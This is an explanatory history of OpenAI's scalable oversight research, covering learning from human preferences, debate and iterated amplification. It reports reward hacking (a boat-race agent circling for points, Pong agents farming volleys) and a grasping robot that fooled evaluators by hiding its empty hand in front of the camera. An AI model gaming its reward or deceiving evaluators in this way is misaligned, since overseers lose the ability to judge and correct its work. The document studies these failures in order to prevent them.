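# Scalable oversight at OpenAI, 2017–2020: the safety team's main research bet and how it held up

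## What problem did OpenAI's safety researchers set out to solve?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to keep human supervision accurate when a task is too large, costly or difficult for people to judge directly. A machine learning model learns from a training signal, which consists of demonstrations, labels or scores that mark some behaviour as better than other behaviour. For most tasks of practical interest, people provide that signal. If they cannot tell good work from bad, they cannot give the model a reliable signal to learn from.

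Between 2017 and 2020, OpenAI's safety researchers treated this as the central difficulty in AI alignment, which is roughly the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Their two main proposals were iterated amplification, which builds a training signal out of answers to easier subquestions, and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The group had only two members when Wiblin (2017) interviewed one of them, the physicist turned machine-learning researcher Dario Amodei, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. The other was Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded as a nonprofit in late 2015, then had about 55 people.

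### Where a training signal comes from

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps to improve its performance, as measured by the training signal. In supervised learning, people supply labels (the right answers for a set of examples), and each step moves the model's outputs closer to them. A model can learn from demonstrations in much the same way, by imitating a person performing the task. In reinforcement learning, the model, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error. A reward function returns a number for what the agent did, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent.

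Machine-learning researchers usually take the training signal as given and study how best to learn from it. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Amodei pointed out that the signal has to come from somewhere, and they sorted tasks by what could supply it. A program can score a game of Go or check that a list is in order. A person can label photographs, or watch an agent and judge how well it did. But nobody can perform or reliably judge some tasks, such as designing a whole transit system or managing every detail of a large computer network's security.

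Writing the reward function by hand to get around the human bottleneck tends to lead to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the intended task. Amodei described an example to Wiblin from a boat-racing video game in which the player earns points by hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the score found a small lagoon full of targets, circled there indefinitely and never finished the race. Circling earned the most points, so it was a correct solution to the problem as specified, but the score that training optimised was only a stand-in for what the designers wanted.

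### Oversight as a matter of cost

The phrase "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a research agenda that Amodei wrote at Google with Christiano, then at Berkeley, and four others. They wanted to restate worries about AI accidents as problems that machine-learning researchers could start experimenting on right away. They chose five and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

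Reward hacking was one of the five problems. Suppose a designer notices that a cleaning robot normally cleans more successfully when it uses more bleach, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Bleach use did correlate with successful cleaning, but only while the robot wasn't rewarded for it. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

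Scalable oversight was a separate item, and the term originally had a narrower meaning than it does now. Amodei and colleagues assumed that the designer knows the correct objective, or can at least evaluate it by some method such as asking a person, but cannot do so often. In their example, the correct objective was how happy the user would be with a robot's work after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. Since no one can do that for every training example, training has to rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These signals track the real objective imperfectly. A robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray phones can check by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it can ask only occasionally.

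To address this problem, Amodei and colleagues proposed research on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions but is scored on all of them. To do well, it must learn which easily obtained signals predict the harder-to-obtain reward, and when they stop doing so. They hoped this would also discourage behaviour such as sweeping a mess under the rug. Hiding the mess makes the user look happy without improving the detailed evaluation, so an agent that is even occasionally given the detailed evaluation has reason to avoid doing it.

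All of this assumes that people have little time to evaluate a system's behavior in detail, but judge it correctly when they do. Amodei was still explaining the problem this way to Wiblin in July 2017, saying that the supervisor may have a clear idea of what needs doing but lacks the time to comment on every action.

### Learning a reward from human choices

By then the team had a working method for making limited human attention go further. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and the London laboratory DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train agents on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write it down as a formula. For example, hardly anyone could make a one-legged simulated robot do a backflip by steering its joints by hand, but anyone can see whether it flipped.

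The agent begins by acting at random. From time to time, the system shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and its output serves as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. As the agent improves, people compare clips of its new behaviour and the system refits the reward model, with all three processes running at once.

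The link between a choice and a reward is a formula for the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here σ¹ and σ² are the clips, *o* and *a* are what the agent observed and did at each step *t*, and *r̂* is the reward model's estimate for that step. The formula adds up the estimated reward over each clip, and the probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give each clip a probability of one half. A clip whose total is higher by 1 gets about 73%, and one whose total is higher by 3 gets about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting *r̂* until these probabilities match people's actual choices as closely as possible. This is the Bradley–Terry model from statistics. Chess ratings use the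 same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that one answer in ten is random, so the fitted model never gives any choice a probability above 95%.

The researchers also trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This was a crude way to find informative comparisons, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

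On eight simulated robotics tasks, only 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to an agent trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons, the method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some cases and fell short in others. In Enduro, a driving game, training on human labels beat the standard algorithm because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, which the game's own score does not. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because very short clips of that game are hard to follow. The human-feedback results come from one training run per task, so they show that the method can work but provide little evidence of how reliably it does.

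The backflip had no existing reward function to use as a benchmark. Teaching the agent to do one took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

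People gave feedback on under 1% of the agents' interactions. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's companion article, put the share nearer 0.1%, which fits the thousandfold saving that Christiano and colleagues reported. Training an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 human labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were so close, making feedback even cheaper would have had little benefit. For tasks like these, the 2016 problem of cost was well on the way to being solved.

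### Two ways for a learned reward to go wrong

The experiments also produced two failures. They look alike, and they call for quite different remedies.

The first appeared when the team collected all the human comparisons at the start of training and none later. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. Leike and colleagues explained that once feedback stops, the agent reaches situations nobody has labelled. The reward model's estimates are unreliable there, and where they are too high, the agent learns the wrong behaviour. This is reward hacking, as in the boat race, except that the proxy reward was learned instead of written by hand. Collecting more labels throughout training fixes the problem.

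The second came up when a simulated robot had to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. OpenAI dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

In the grasping task, the reward model had presumably learned to predict accurately what people would approve of, but people approved of the wrong behaviour. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced that behaviour. Changing what the evaluators could see helped, but somebody first had to notice that the hand was empty. One anecdote with an easy remedy does not establish that people will be fooled on difficult tasks in general. But it is a very small example of the failure that the team came to worry about most, and OpenAI drew the general lesson at the time that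 the method performs only as well as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like.

### From cost to ability

Before the preference experiments came out, Christiano (2017) listed the expense of human feedback and the limits of human judgment under separate research headings in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*. In Christiano's example of urban planning, one can hope to reach human-level judgment about how to lay out a city by training a system to produce plans that sound good to people. But Christiano wrote that it is completely unclear how to train the system to do better than people, unless someone spends billions of dollars building what it suggests and reports back on which ideas worked.

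By 2019 this was the team's standard way of presenting its work. At a conference that January, Amanda Askell, a researcher at OpenAI, presented the claim that human feedback is not scalable and asked the audience to consider whether a proposed traffic system would be safer and cheaper than the current one (Future of Life Institute slides, 2019). Askell's fuller slide deck, the Future of Life Institute's *Iterated Amplification and Debate*, calls the difficulty the "training signal problem" and illustrates it with a graph of reward against the strength of the AI system. One curve shows the reward as a human would estimate it, and the other shows the actual reward, meaning how good the behaviour really is. The curves match up to a point marked as human level and then diverge.

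Training can use only people's estimate of how good a system's work is. While the system is weak, people can catch its mistakes, so it generally has to do better work to raise that estimate. Once it can produce work that people cannot properly assess, some of that work will look better than it is, and training favours whatever scores highly, whether or not it is good.

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on debate at OpenAI, used the same graph three months later in *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019). His title for it was more guarded: direct human feedback "might break" for AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human abilities in all areas). The caution was appropriate, because the graph is a sketch of a conjecture, has no units and isn't based on data.

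It is also not obvious that the curves should separate at human level. Irving acknowledged that the point would vary by task. Judging is often easier than doing, as the backflip showed, and on such tasks the curves may stay together long after the system outperforms any person. With the grasping robot, they separated even though the robot was far below human ability. It seems better to read "human level" as the point where evaluators, with the time and the view of the work they actually have, stop catching errors. Jan Leike, one of the DeepMind researchers on the preference experiments, later moved towards a similar formulation. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), he found it clearer to speak of supervising AI on hard tasks than of supervising an agent smarter than its supervisors.

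Irving's stated goal was AI that reliably does what people want, and what they would still want if they understood all the consequences. The "actual" reward is therefore the judgment people would reach with full understanding. Nobody can observe that judgment, so any training signal is an attempt to approximate it.

### Why Christiano chose this problem

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) called an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The definition covers motives, not knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant was trying to get what that person wanted. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the more specific term "intent alignment".

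A bad training signal threatens alignment in this sense because a system rewarded for impressing people may well end up trying to impress them. But Christiano warned against equating a system's motives with the objective that shaped it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans do not generally aim at it. By the same reasoning, even a perfect signal would not guarantee a well-motivated system.

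The researchers put so much weight on the signal partly because the problem was neglected. Of the three research directions in *Directions and desiderata*, Christiano considered robustness (making systems behave acceptably in situations unlike their training) hard but widely recognised, and saw reward learning quickly gaining popularity. He saw almost no work on the third, surpassing human judgment without abandoning human preferences.

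From late 2016, Christiano worked on the assumption that advanced AI might come from known machine-learning methods with more computing power and data, without any new insight into the nature of intelligence. He called this "prosaic" AGI and claimed only that its probability was "above 10%", which was enough to make it worth preparing for. It was an attractive case to study because research could begin at once. The known methods already showed the outline of the problem, which is that reinforcement learning is good at maximising quantities that are easy to measure. People can already write an objective for an agent that runs a company for profit, but not for one that maintains law and order.

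Some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that had worked on AI risk for much longer, thought that aligning a system built this way was probably infeasible and that safety first required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that alignment is impossible, and that a convincing argument for this would be valuable because it would give AI developers a reason to coordinate and hold back.

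The last requirement was that an aligned system be competitive, ideally as capable and efficient as the best unaligned one. In *Directions and desiderata*, Christiano observed that avoiding unsafe AI is easy because one can always build a spreadsheet instead, so the question is how much one has to give up. He would count a method as a success if the share of resources that goes to alignment shrank towards zero as systems grew more powerful. If safety greatly reduces efficiency, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the most risk, and preventing that takes agreement among companies and among countries. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI was more willing to settle for AI with very narrow capabilities.

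The need to stay competitive makes the training signal problem hard to sidestep. Without that need, developers could limit AI to work that people can check, where the curves on Askell's graph agree. Christiano rejected that option because it would forgo an enormous amount of value and would last only as long as everyone with access to AI observed the limit. How persuasive this is depends on how much coordination one thinks possible. Christiano granted that society could bear some loss of efficiency for the sake of safety, and wanted research to make that loss as small as possible.

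A suitable method would have to supply a signal for superhuman work with little extra overhead. One candidate was an ambitious form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from how they behave and then applies greater intelligence to satisfying those values. It needs an accurate model of how human behaviour, including mistakes, relates to human preferences, and no one had such a model. The OpenAI team worked on the other candidate, which Irving's slides summarise as "AIs help supervise AIs".

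## How much of OpenAI's safety work rested on this idea?

Only one part of OpenAI's safety team worked on the idea that AIs should help supervise AIs. In his slides for the April 2019 talk, Irving divided the organisation into Capability, Safety and Policy, and Safety into four subteams: Reflection, Clarity, Robustness and Foresight. Amplification and debate were both Reflection projects.

### The four subteams

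Reflection's job was to learn what people want by asking them questions, and to get answers they would still endorse "after reflection". In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview from the month before the talk, Irving gave an example of why the first answer may not be good enough. When researchers sent employers pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, applicants with white-sounding names got significantly more callbacks than those with black-sounding names. A system trained on those employers' choices would presumably learn the bias too. Irving hoped an AI could help the same employer judge better by pointing out the possible bias and drawing attention to education and experience. Amplification and debate were attempts to approximate such considered judgments with a procedure that could also serve as a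 training algorithm.

Clarity worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Its researchers would at first only observe networks, but later they might remove undesirable processes they found, either through training or by editing the network directly.

Robustness researchers studied what happens when training uses the right objective. They wanted to know whether anyone could tell that a system had achieved it, whether trial and error during training might cause a disaster, and whether some inputs would still produce bad behaviour. Foresight researchers studied how neural networks change as they get larger, partly to help predict whether and when AGI might arrive. Neither subject depends much on whether people can judge a system's work. For example, an agent with a perfect reward function can still break something valuable while it is learning.

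Scalable oversight was only part of the work, even within Reflection's area. Irving told the podcast that learning what people want had three parts: the mechanics of learning from small amounts of imperfect data, studying how people respond to questions, and "scalability", in which he included amplification and debate.

The slides give no headcounts, however, and Irving saw more connections between the subteams than the chart shows. He suspected that debate works only if the human judge is good enough, and that people may be close to the minimum. His ideas for widening the margin included better predictions of uncertainty, which was a Robustness topic, and a better policy environment. He also thought that a debater might need to show the judge a malicious thought inside its opponent, which would require combining debate with interpretability. In Irving's view, much of the other groups' work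 could therefore support debate, though those groups may have seen their work differently.

### Who did the work

OpenAI announced in August 2016 that Amodei had joined from Google Brain. Brockman's *Team update* from earlier that year lists Christiano as a PhD student at Berkeley. The January 2017 *Team update*, published when OpenAI had 45 people, lists him among the former interns who had joined full-time.

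Irving joined that summer. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he recalled that Christiano was already writing down schemes that used language and reasoning to break tasks into pieces, so the basic idea predated most of the team. Irving led Reflection for a time, and Christiano was leading it by 2020. Irving mentions his time as leader in *Why I joined AISI*, which explains his later move to the British government's AI Safety Institute.

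Askell was presenting the team's ideas in public by January 2019. Irving also hired Beth Barnes, who was running experiments at OpenAI by the second half of that year. Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang were then the main researchers in "Reflection-Humans", a group within Reflection.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the group's aim as finding ways for an evaluator who is not an expert to get correct and helpful answers from experts. They compared the problem to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy or wrong answers that look good. A payment scheme that gave the physicist a reason to be helpful might also work as a training scheme for an AI with superhuman knowledge of physics. The group could therefore start experimenting with people in place of AI systems before language models could argue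 well.

The group had contact with the rest of the team. A conversation with Chelsea Voss, who also worked on Reflection's language-model research, inspired one of its debate rules. Barnes and colleagues also thanked staff at Ought, a research nonprofit that had Christiano on its board by 2021.

### Was it the main bet?

The publications are good reason to think that much of OpenAI's safety work rested on this idea. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, and Christiano and Amodei presented amplification the same year. These three researchers were the two founding members of the safety group and a future leader of Reflection, and they were offering a route to superhuman AI rather than a fix for a narrow fault. In its announcement of the debate proposal, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI said it believed that this or a similar approach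 could eventually train AI to do tasks far beyond human ability "while remaining in line with human preferences."

OpenAI's recruitment followed the same plan. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argued publicly that alignment research should include studying people, and two months later Irving said in slides that OpenAI was actively trying to hire social scientists. They were unusual recruits for a machine-learning laboratory. Irving explained that these alignment schemes seem to depend on how well people perform in them.

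The public talks are weaker evidence, because people tend to talk about their own work. When the podcast's host asked how debate fitted into OpenAI's research, Irving replied that OpenAI was broadly pursuing safety by learning a model of what humans want and training agents to satisfy it. In the April talk, he covered all four subteams on one slide and spent the rest of the time on Reflection. A talk by someone from Clarity would probably have left a different impression.

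Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) is better evidence. Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, described Reflection as the main group working on alignment at the end of 2020, apart from interpretability. A commenter who criticised other parts of the post went further and called Reflection the only team officially working on safety. Hilton did not mention Robustness or Foresight. They may have shrunk or merged by then, or he may not have counted their work as alignment.

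Reflection's work by 2020 is also one reason to doubt that scalable oversight organised the whole effort. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes a joint project of the team, which trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. The project used human preferences directly, without amplification or debate, on a task that people can judge unaided. The researchers gave longer-term worries about misaligned AI as part of their motivation, so the project fits as groundwork for scalable oversight. Still, the team's long-term theory did not determine everything it did from day to day.

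Amodei may also have been less committed to scalable oversight than his name on the papers suggests. Irving told 80,000 Hours that in 2018 or 2019 the two of them sketched a disagreement on blackboards. Amodei thought that if a model was trained on plenty of good behaviour and then scaled up, the good behaviour would generalise. Irving expected an abrupt shift between human-level and superhuman systems, and did not trust training data from below the shift to determine what happened above it. If Amodei was right, a reliable signal on tasks that people can judge might be nearly enough, and scalable oversight would matter much less. This is Irving's memory of a conversation from at least seven years earlier, and he still holds his side of the argument. But it suggests that he and Amodei, who both co-wrote the debate paper, disagreed about how badly anyone needed such a method.

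Finally, many people who cared about safety worked elsewhere in the organisation. Amodei became vice president of research, helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and set OpenAI's research direction together with Ilya Sutskever. The commenter on Hilton's post believed that a substantial number of staff, including many engineers, had joined because of safety but worked in other roles. So although Reflection was probably the main alignment team and scalable oversight was its main long-term idea, most of OpenAI's safety-minded staff may not have based their work on it.

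### The break-up

On 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that year, a service that gave customers access to its language models. It was now reorganising to bring research, product and safety closer together, and made safety a key part of Mira Murati's new role as senior vice president for research, product and partnerships.

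The announcement named nobody else who was leaving. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion from the time, gives a longer list. Clark and Chris Olah, who led interpretability research, had announced their departures on Twitter. Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Ben Mann had reportedly left too. According to LinkedIn profiles, Amodei's sister Daniela left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Askell in February. The new project became the AI company Anthropic, which most of these people joined.

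Christiano also left in early 2021, but he went to the Alignment Research Center, which he went on to direct. That spring, in his *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, he said he had left mainly to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment, and that OpenAI was not the best place for it. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and the committee that oversees the company's safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

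Leike had joined OpenAI from DeepMind by the time Christiano's departure became public, and he took over the alignment team. The Reflection team changed its name to Alignment sometime before August 2022.

Hilton wrote his post partly to correct the belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. He counted seven members of Reflection at the time of the split and pointed to the summarisation paper for their names. Asterisks in the paper mark seven of its nine authors as part of the joint team project: Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Daniel Ziegler, Ryan Lowe, Chelsea Voss and Christiano. In August 2022, four of the seven were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic.

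The commenter accepted that this was literally true but expected it to mislead readers. They said, while admitting they might be wrong, that many of the people who left had come to OpenAI because of safety and disagreed strongly with its leadership, mostly about safety. Some went to Anthropic, and others went to Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, or worked independently. Counting only the members of one team would miss most of them.

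Another commenter, Howie Lempel, agreed and added names. The three members of Reflection who had left included its leader. Dario Amodei had led the safety team before his promotion and had co-written the same summarisation paper, but did not count as one of the seven. Daniela Amodei had overseen the safety and policy teams. Olah had led interpretability, Henighan had worked on technical safety, and Clark, Askell and Danny Hernandez had all come from the policy team. Lempel warned against reading too much into the list because it relied partly on LinkedIn, he had no inside knowledge of OpenAI, and he had not tried to count new arrivals as carefully, though he mentioned Leike and two others.

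Hilton responded by adding a note that the count was not meant to fully describe the split. In a December 2023 review of the post, he wrote that he mainly regretted mentioning Anthropic at all, because he had only wanted to show that OpenAI still had the capacity for alignment research. He later became more critical of the company, and in March 2026 he warned readers that OpenAI and its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. Sam Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft of the 2022 post, but the critics never disputed the count itself.

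The disagreement was over whose departure mattered, and the answer depends partly on which of Irving's four subjects one considers. Hilton acknowledged that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the split. Lempel believed that McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, a consultant who also went to Anthropic, had led the research on how models improve with scale, which was Foresight's subject. OpenAI kept the most people in learning from human feedback.

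The original programme had still lost at least three of the four people who had been its main researchers on debate with human participants a year earlier. Irving and Barnes were not among Hilton's seven, and Christiano had also left, so only Ouyang could have remained. By 2022, according to Hilton, OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers, some working on its current products and others on methods for models that humans could not supervise. The critical commenter put the number closer to 10, because they regarded some of the projects Hilton included as research into making models more capable.

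## How does iterated amplification work, and what did its first test show?

Iterated amplification, the older of the Reflection team's two main ideas, trains a model to match the answers a person reaches with help from copies of that model. The person usually gets further with help than without it, so these answers should be a little better than the model's own. Once the model learns to match them, it is a better helper, and the person can use it to reach even better answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) describes the full algorithm and its first test.

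When OpenAI announced the method, it assumed that a person can identify the smaller parts of a given piece of a task and can do the smallest pieces unaided. For example, a person can divide the job of securing a large network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. After enough further divisions, someone only has to decide whether one line of a log file is suspicious.

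### One round of training

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. They write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the two working together, with H in charge and several copies of X answering H's questions. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The system draws a question Q from a large set of training questions.
2. H asks a subquestion whose answer would help with Q.
3. The current version of X answers it. H reads the answer and asks another subquestion, up to a fixed number.
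4. H combines the subanswers into an answer A.
5. Training adjusts X so that, given only Q, it becomes more likely to output A.

Researchers call the last step distillation because it packs the result of a slow, many-step process into a model that answers at once.

X starts out answering at random, so its first subanswers are useless and H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easier ones for X, and X learns the harder answers too. Throughout training, Amplifyᴴ(X) stays modestly better than X alone, so X can keep learning from it.

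X needs far more examples than any person could work through, so Christiano and colleagues trained another model, H′, to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines the answers. H′ then stands in for H, and X learns from Amplifyᴴ′(X). Splitting a question is easier than answering it from scratch, so H′ should need much less data than X. The person still has to supply some new examples throughout training, because X's subanswers change as it improves and H′ must predict how the person would respond to them.

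### A worked example

One of the test problems involves permutations, which are rules that shuffle a fixed set of items. For example, a rule σ on the numbers 1 to 8 might send 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5 and 5 back to 1, and swap 4 and 8. One possible question is where 1 ends up after applying the rule eight times, written σ⁸(1).

H asks X where 1 ends up after four applications, and X answers 7. H then asks where 7 ends up after four applications, and X answers 6. H gives 6 as the answer, and X is then trained to answer the original question with 6. Applying the rule by hand confirms the result: 1, 3, 6, 2, 7, 5, 1, 3, 6.

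The general recipe halves the number of applications each time, with one extra application when the number is odd:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

H can look up a single application of σ, so H can work out two or three applications without X. Once X has learned those, H can use X to handle four to seven applications, then eight to fifteen, and so on, reaching 63 in five stages. Without X, H would have to follow every branch down to the individual lookups, and the number of lookups would double at each stage. X saves that work by answering for a whole branch at once.

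The same example shows how a mistake can spread. Suppose X wrongly answers 5 to the first subquestion. H then asks where 5 ends up after four applications, X correctly answers 2, and H gives 2 as the final answer. Training now teaches X this false answer, and no step in the algorithm checks it against the truth. The mistake goes away only if X gets better at answering questions about four applications. In this problem it does, because those answers are built from answers about two applications, which are built from correct lookups.

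### Learning without an outside reward

The method closely resembles Expert Iteration, the approach behind DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests promising moves, and a search program uses them to look several moves ahead. The search finds better moves than the network alone, so the network trains on the search's choices, which improves the next search. In iterated amplification, H and the copies of X take the place of the search.

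In Go, the rules define winning, so the search has a clear objective and bad habits eventually lead to lost games. Iterated amplification has no such objective. A good answer is defined only by how H splits questions and combines the results, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts. For instance, someone comparing two transit systems has to decide how much money reliability is worth. X is supposed to learn these judgments while it learns to do the task.

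This makes the method usable on tasks that nobody can score, but it also removes a safeguard. If H has a mistaken idea of how to weigh evidence, every round of training passes it on, and there is no outside result, such as a lost game, to reveal the mistake. Christiano accepted that amplification could not do better than letting a person think for as long as they liked. He thought this was good enough because he expected people with unlimited time to settle on adequate answers.

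### The ideal that the method approximates

If nothing went wrong, this process would produce what Christiano called HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), first published in January 2016, imagines a man called Hugh who can question a machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end.

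HCH is meant to define a target, the judgment that people would reach with full understanding. Nobody could run it, because the tree of copies is unlimited. Christiano thought it was the best precise definition of such a judgment then available, although he said it had plenty of problems.

A reader of the post pointed out that the definition may not pick out a single process. HCH is a fixed point, meaning a way of answering questions that gives the same answers Hugh would give when consulting it. There may be many of these, some of them strange. In the extreme case where Hugh always repeated the machine's answers, any set of answers would fit the definition. One way to choose among the fixed points is to build the tree from the bottom, starting with Hugh alone, then Hugh with unaided copies, then another level. If the answers stop changing as the tree grows, they give one particular fixed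 point. Iterated amplification builds up its answers in a similar way.

Whether HCH could solve hard problems depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that hard thinking can be split into small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question about a field of physics you have never heard of. You would probably fail on your own, but you can give up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also experience 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back immediately. If each copy has 100 assistants too, the resulting tree contains 10,101 people who think for over 2,500 hours in total, with no one thinking for longer than 15 minutes.

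The hypothesis is that such a tree, with enough levels, could do whatever one person could do by thinking for months, and eventually more. This is only a claim about ability, so it could be true even if the result were not aligned. It could also be true of people but be of little use for training AI, if no model could learn to match the tree's output. Ought later tested the hypothesis with human participants.

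### The 2018 experiment

In the first test of iterated amplification, Christiano and colleagues used short programs instead of people as H. They wrote one for each of five computing problems, and each program split questions in a fixed way. The researchers pretended not to know the problems' solutions, then used them to check X's answers.

| Problem | What X has to answer | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
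|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of a shuffle of 64 items | Apply the shuffle half as many times, twice over | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions, many of which refer to earlier ones | Look up the definition, then evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function's values over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
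| Union find | The label of the connected group that contains a given point | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The number of steps between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links | Find the first point on the route, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

X was a Transformer, the kind of neural network used in modern language models, but it handled only short strings of symbols. It took in the whole problem, such as the full list of links in a network. H and H′ never saw the whole problem and worked only with questions and answers, as a person would if a task were too big to take in. The program could also ask simple factual questions, such as whether a link runs from one point to another, and get correct answers without going through X.

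The researchers began with problems of size 8 and increased the size towards 64 whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers it was training on. They also asked many questions about each problem, so that X had to process the problem only once. This sped up training about tenfold.

In the shortest-path program, the subquestions need not be smaller than the original question. To find the first point on a route, the program sends X that same question. It then gets a second candidate, either from X again or by picking a random neighbour, and uses further questions about distance to choose between the two. An ordinary program written this way would call itself forever, but the current X always returns some answer, however poor, and each round of training can improve on it. If the subanswers contradict each other, the program returns a question mark instead of a guess.

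For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers. With amplification, the model learned all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps. Amplification also used about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and X had to generate the answers that X trained on. OpenAI described the goal as matching supervised learning with less information, and by that standard the experiment succeeded.

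Amplification needed far less supervision than supervised learning. It called the splitting program, H, between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. If a person had been doing the splitting, thousands of calls would have been a manageable labelling project, but tens of millions would have been impossible. However, the count covers only calls to H. The computer could also generate as many practice problems as training required and look up any simple fact about them without adding to the count, which would be much harder to arrange for transit systems.

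The experiment also showed that X could learn from answers that depended on X itself, with no outside score to guide it. Early errors could have compounded, but accuracy rose first on the questions that needed the fewest splits and then on harder ones. X was always slightly less accurate than Amplifyᴴ′(X), and Amplifyᴴ′(X) was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X was on questions one level below. To keep training stable, the researchers had H′ query an average of recent versions of X rather than only the latest one.

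The test assumed the most doubtful part of the proposal, though, because every splitting program was correct and simple enough for H′ to learn from at most 24,000 calls to it. The researchers also chose training questions that already covered every subquestion the programs would generate. On a realistic task, designers would have to work out which questions to use. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn their messy ways of doing so. The results support the claim that a model can learn from good decompositions if someone can supply them.

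### Imitating the answer or being rewarded for it

In the 2018 experiment, X learned by imitation, meaning it was trained to output the same answer as Amplifyᴴ′(X). Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use reward instead. With reward, X produces an answer, the person and the copies of X judge it together, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more likely. Christiano's HCH post distinguishes two matching versions of the ideal. In one, a model predicts what a person would say after consulting the model. In the other, the model tries to get the best possible evaluation from a person who can consult it.

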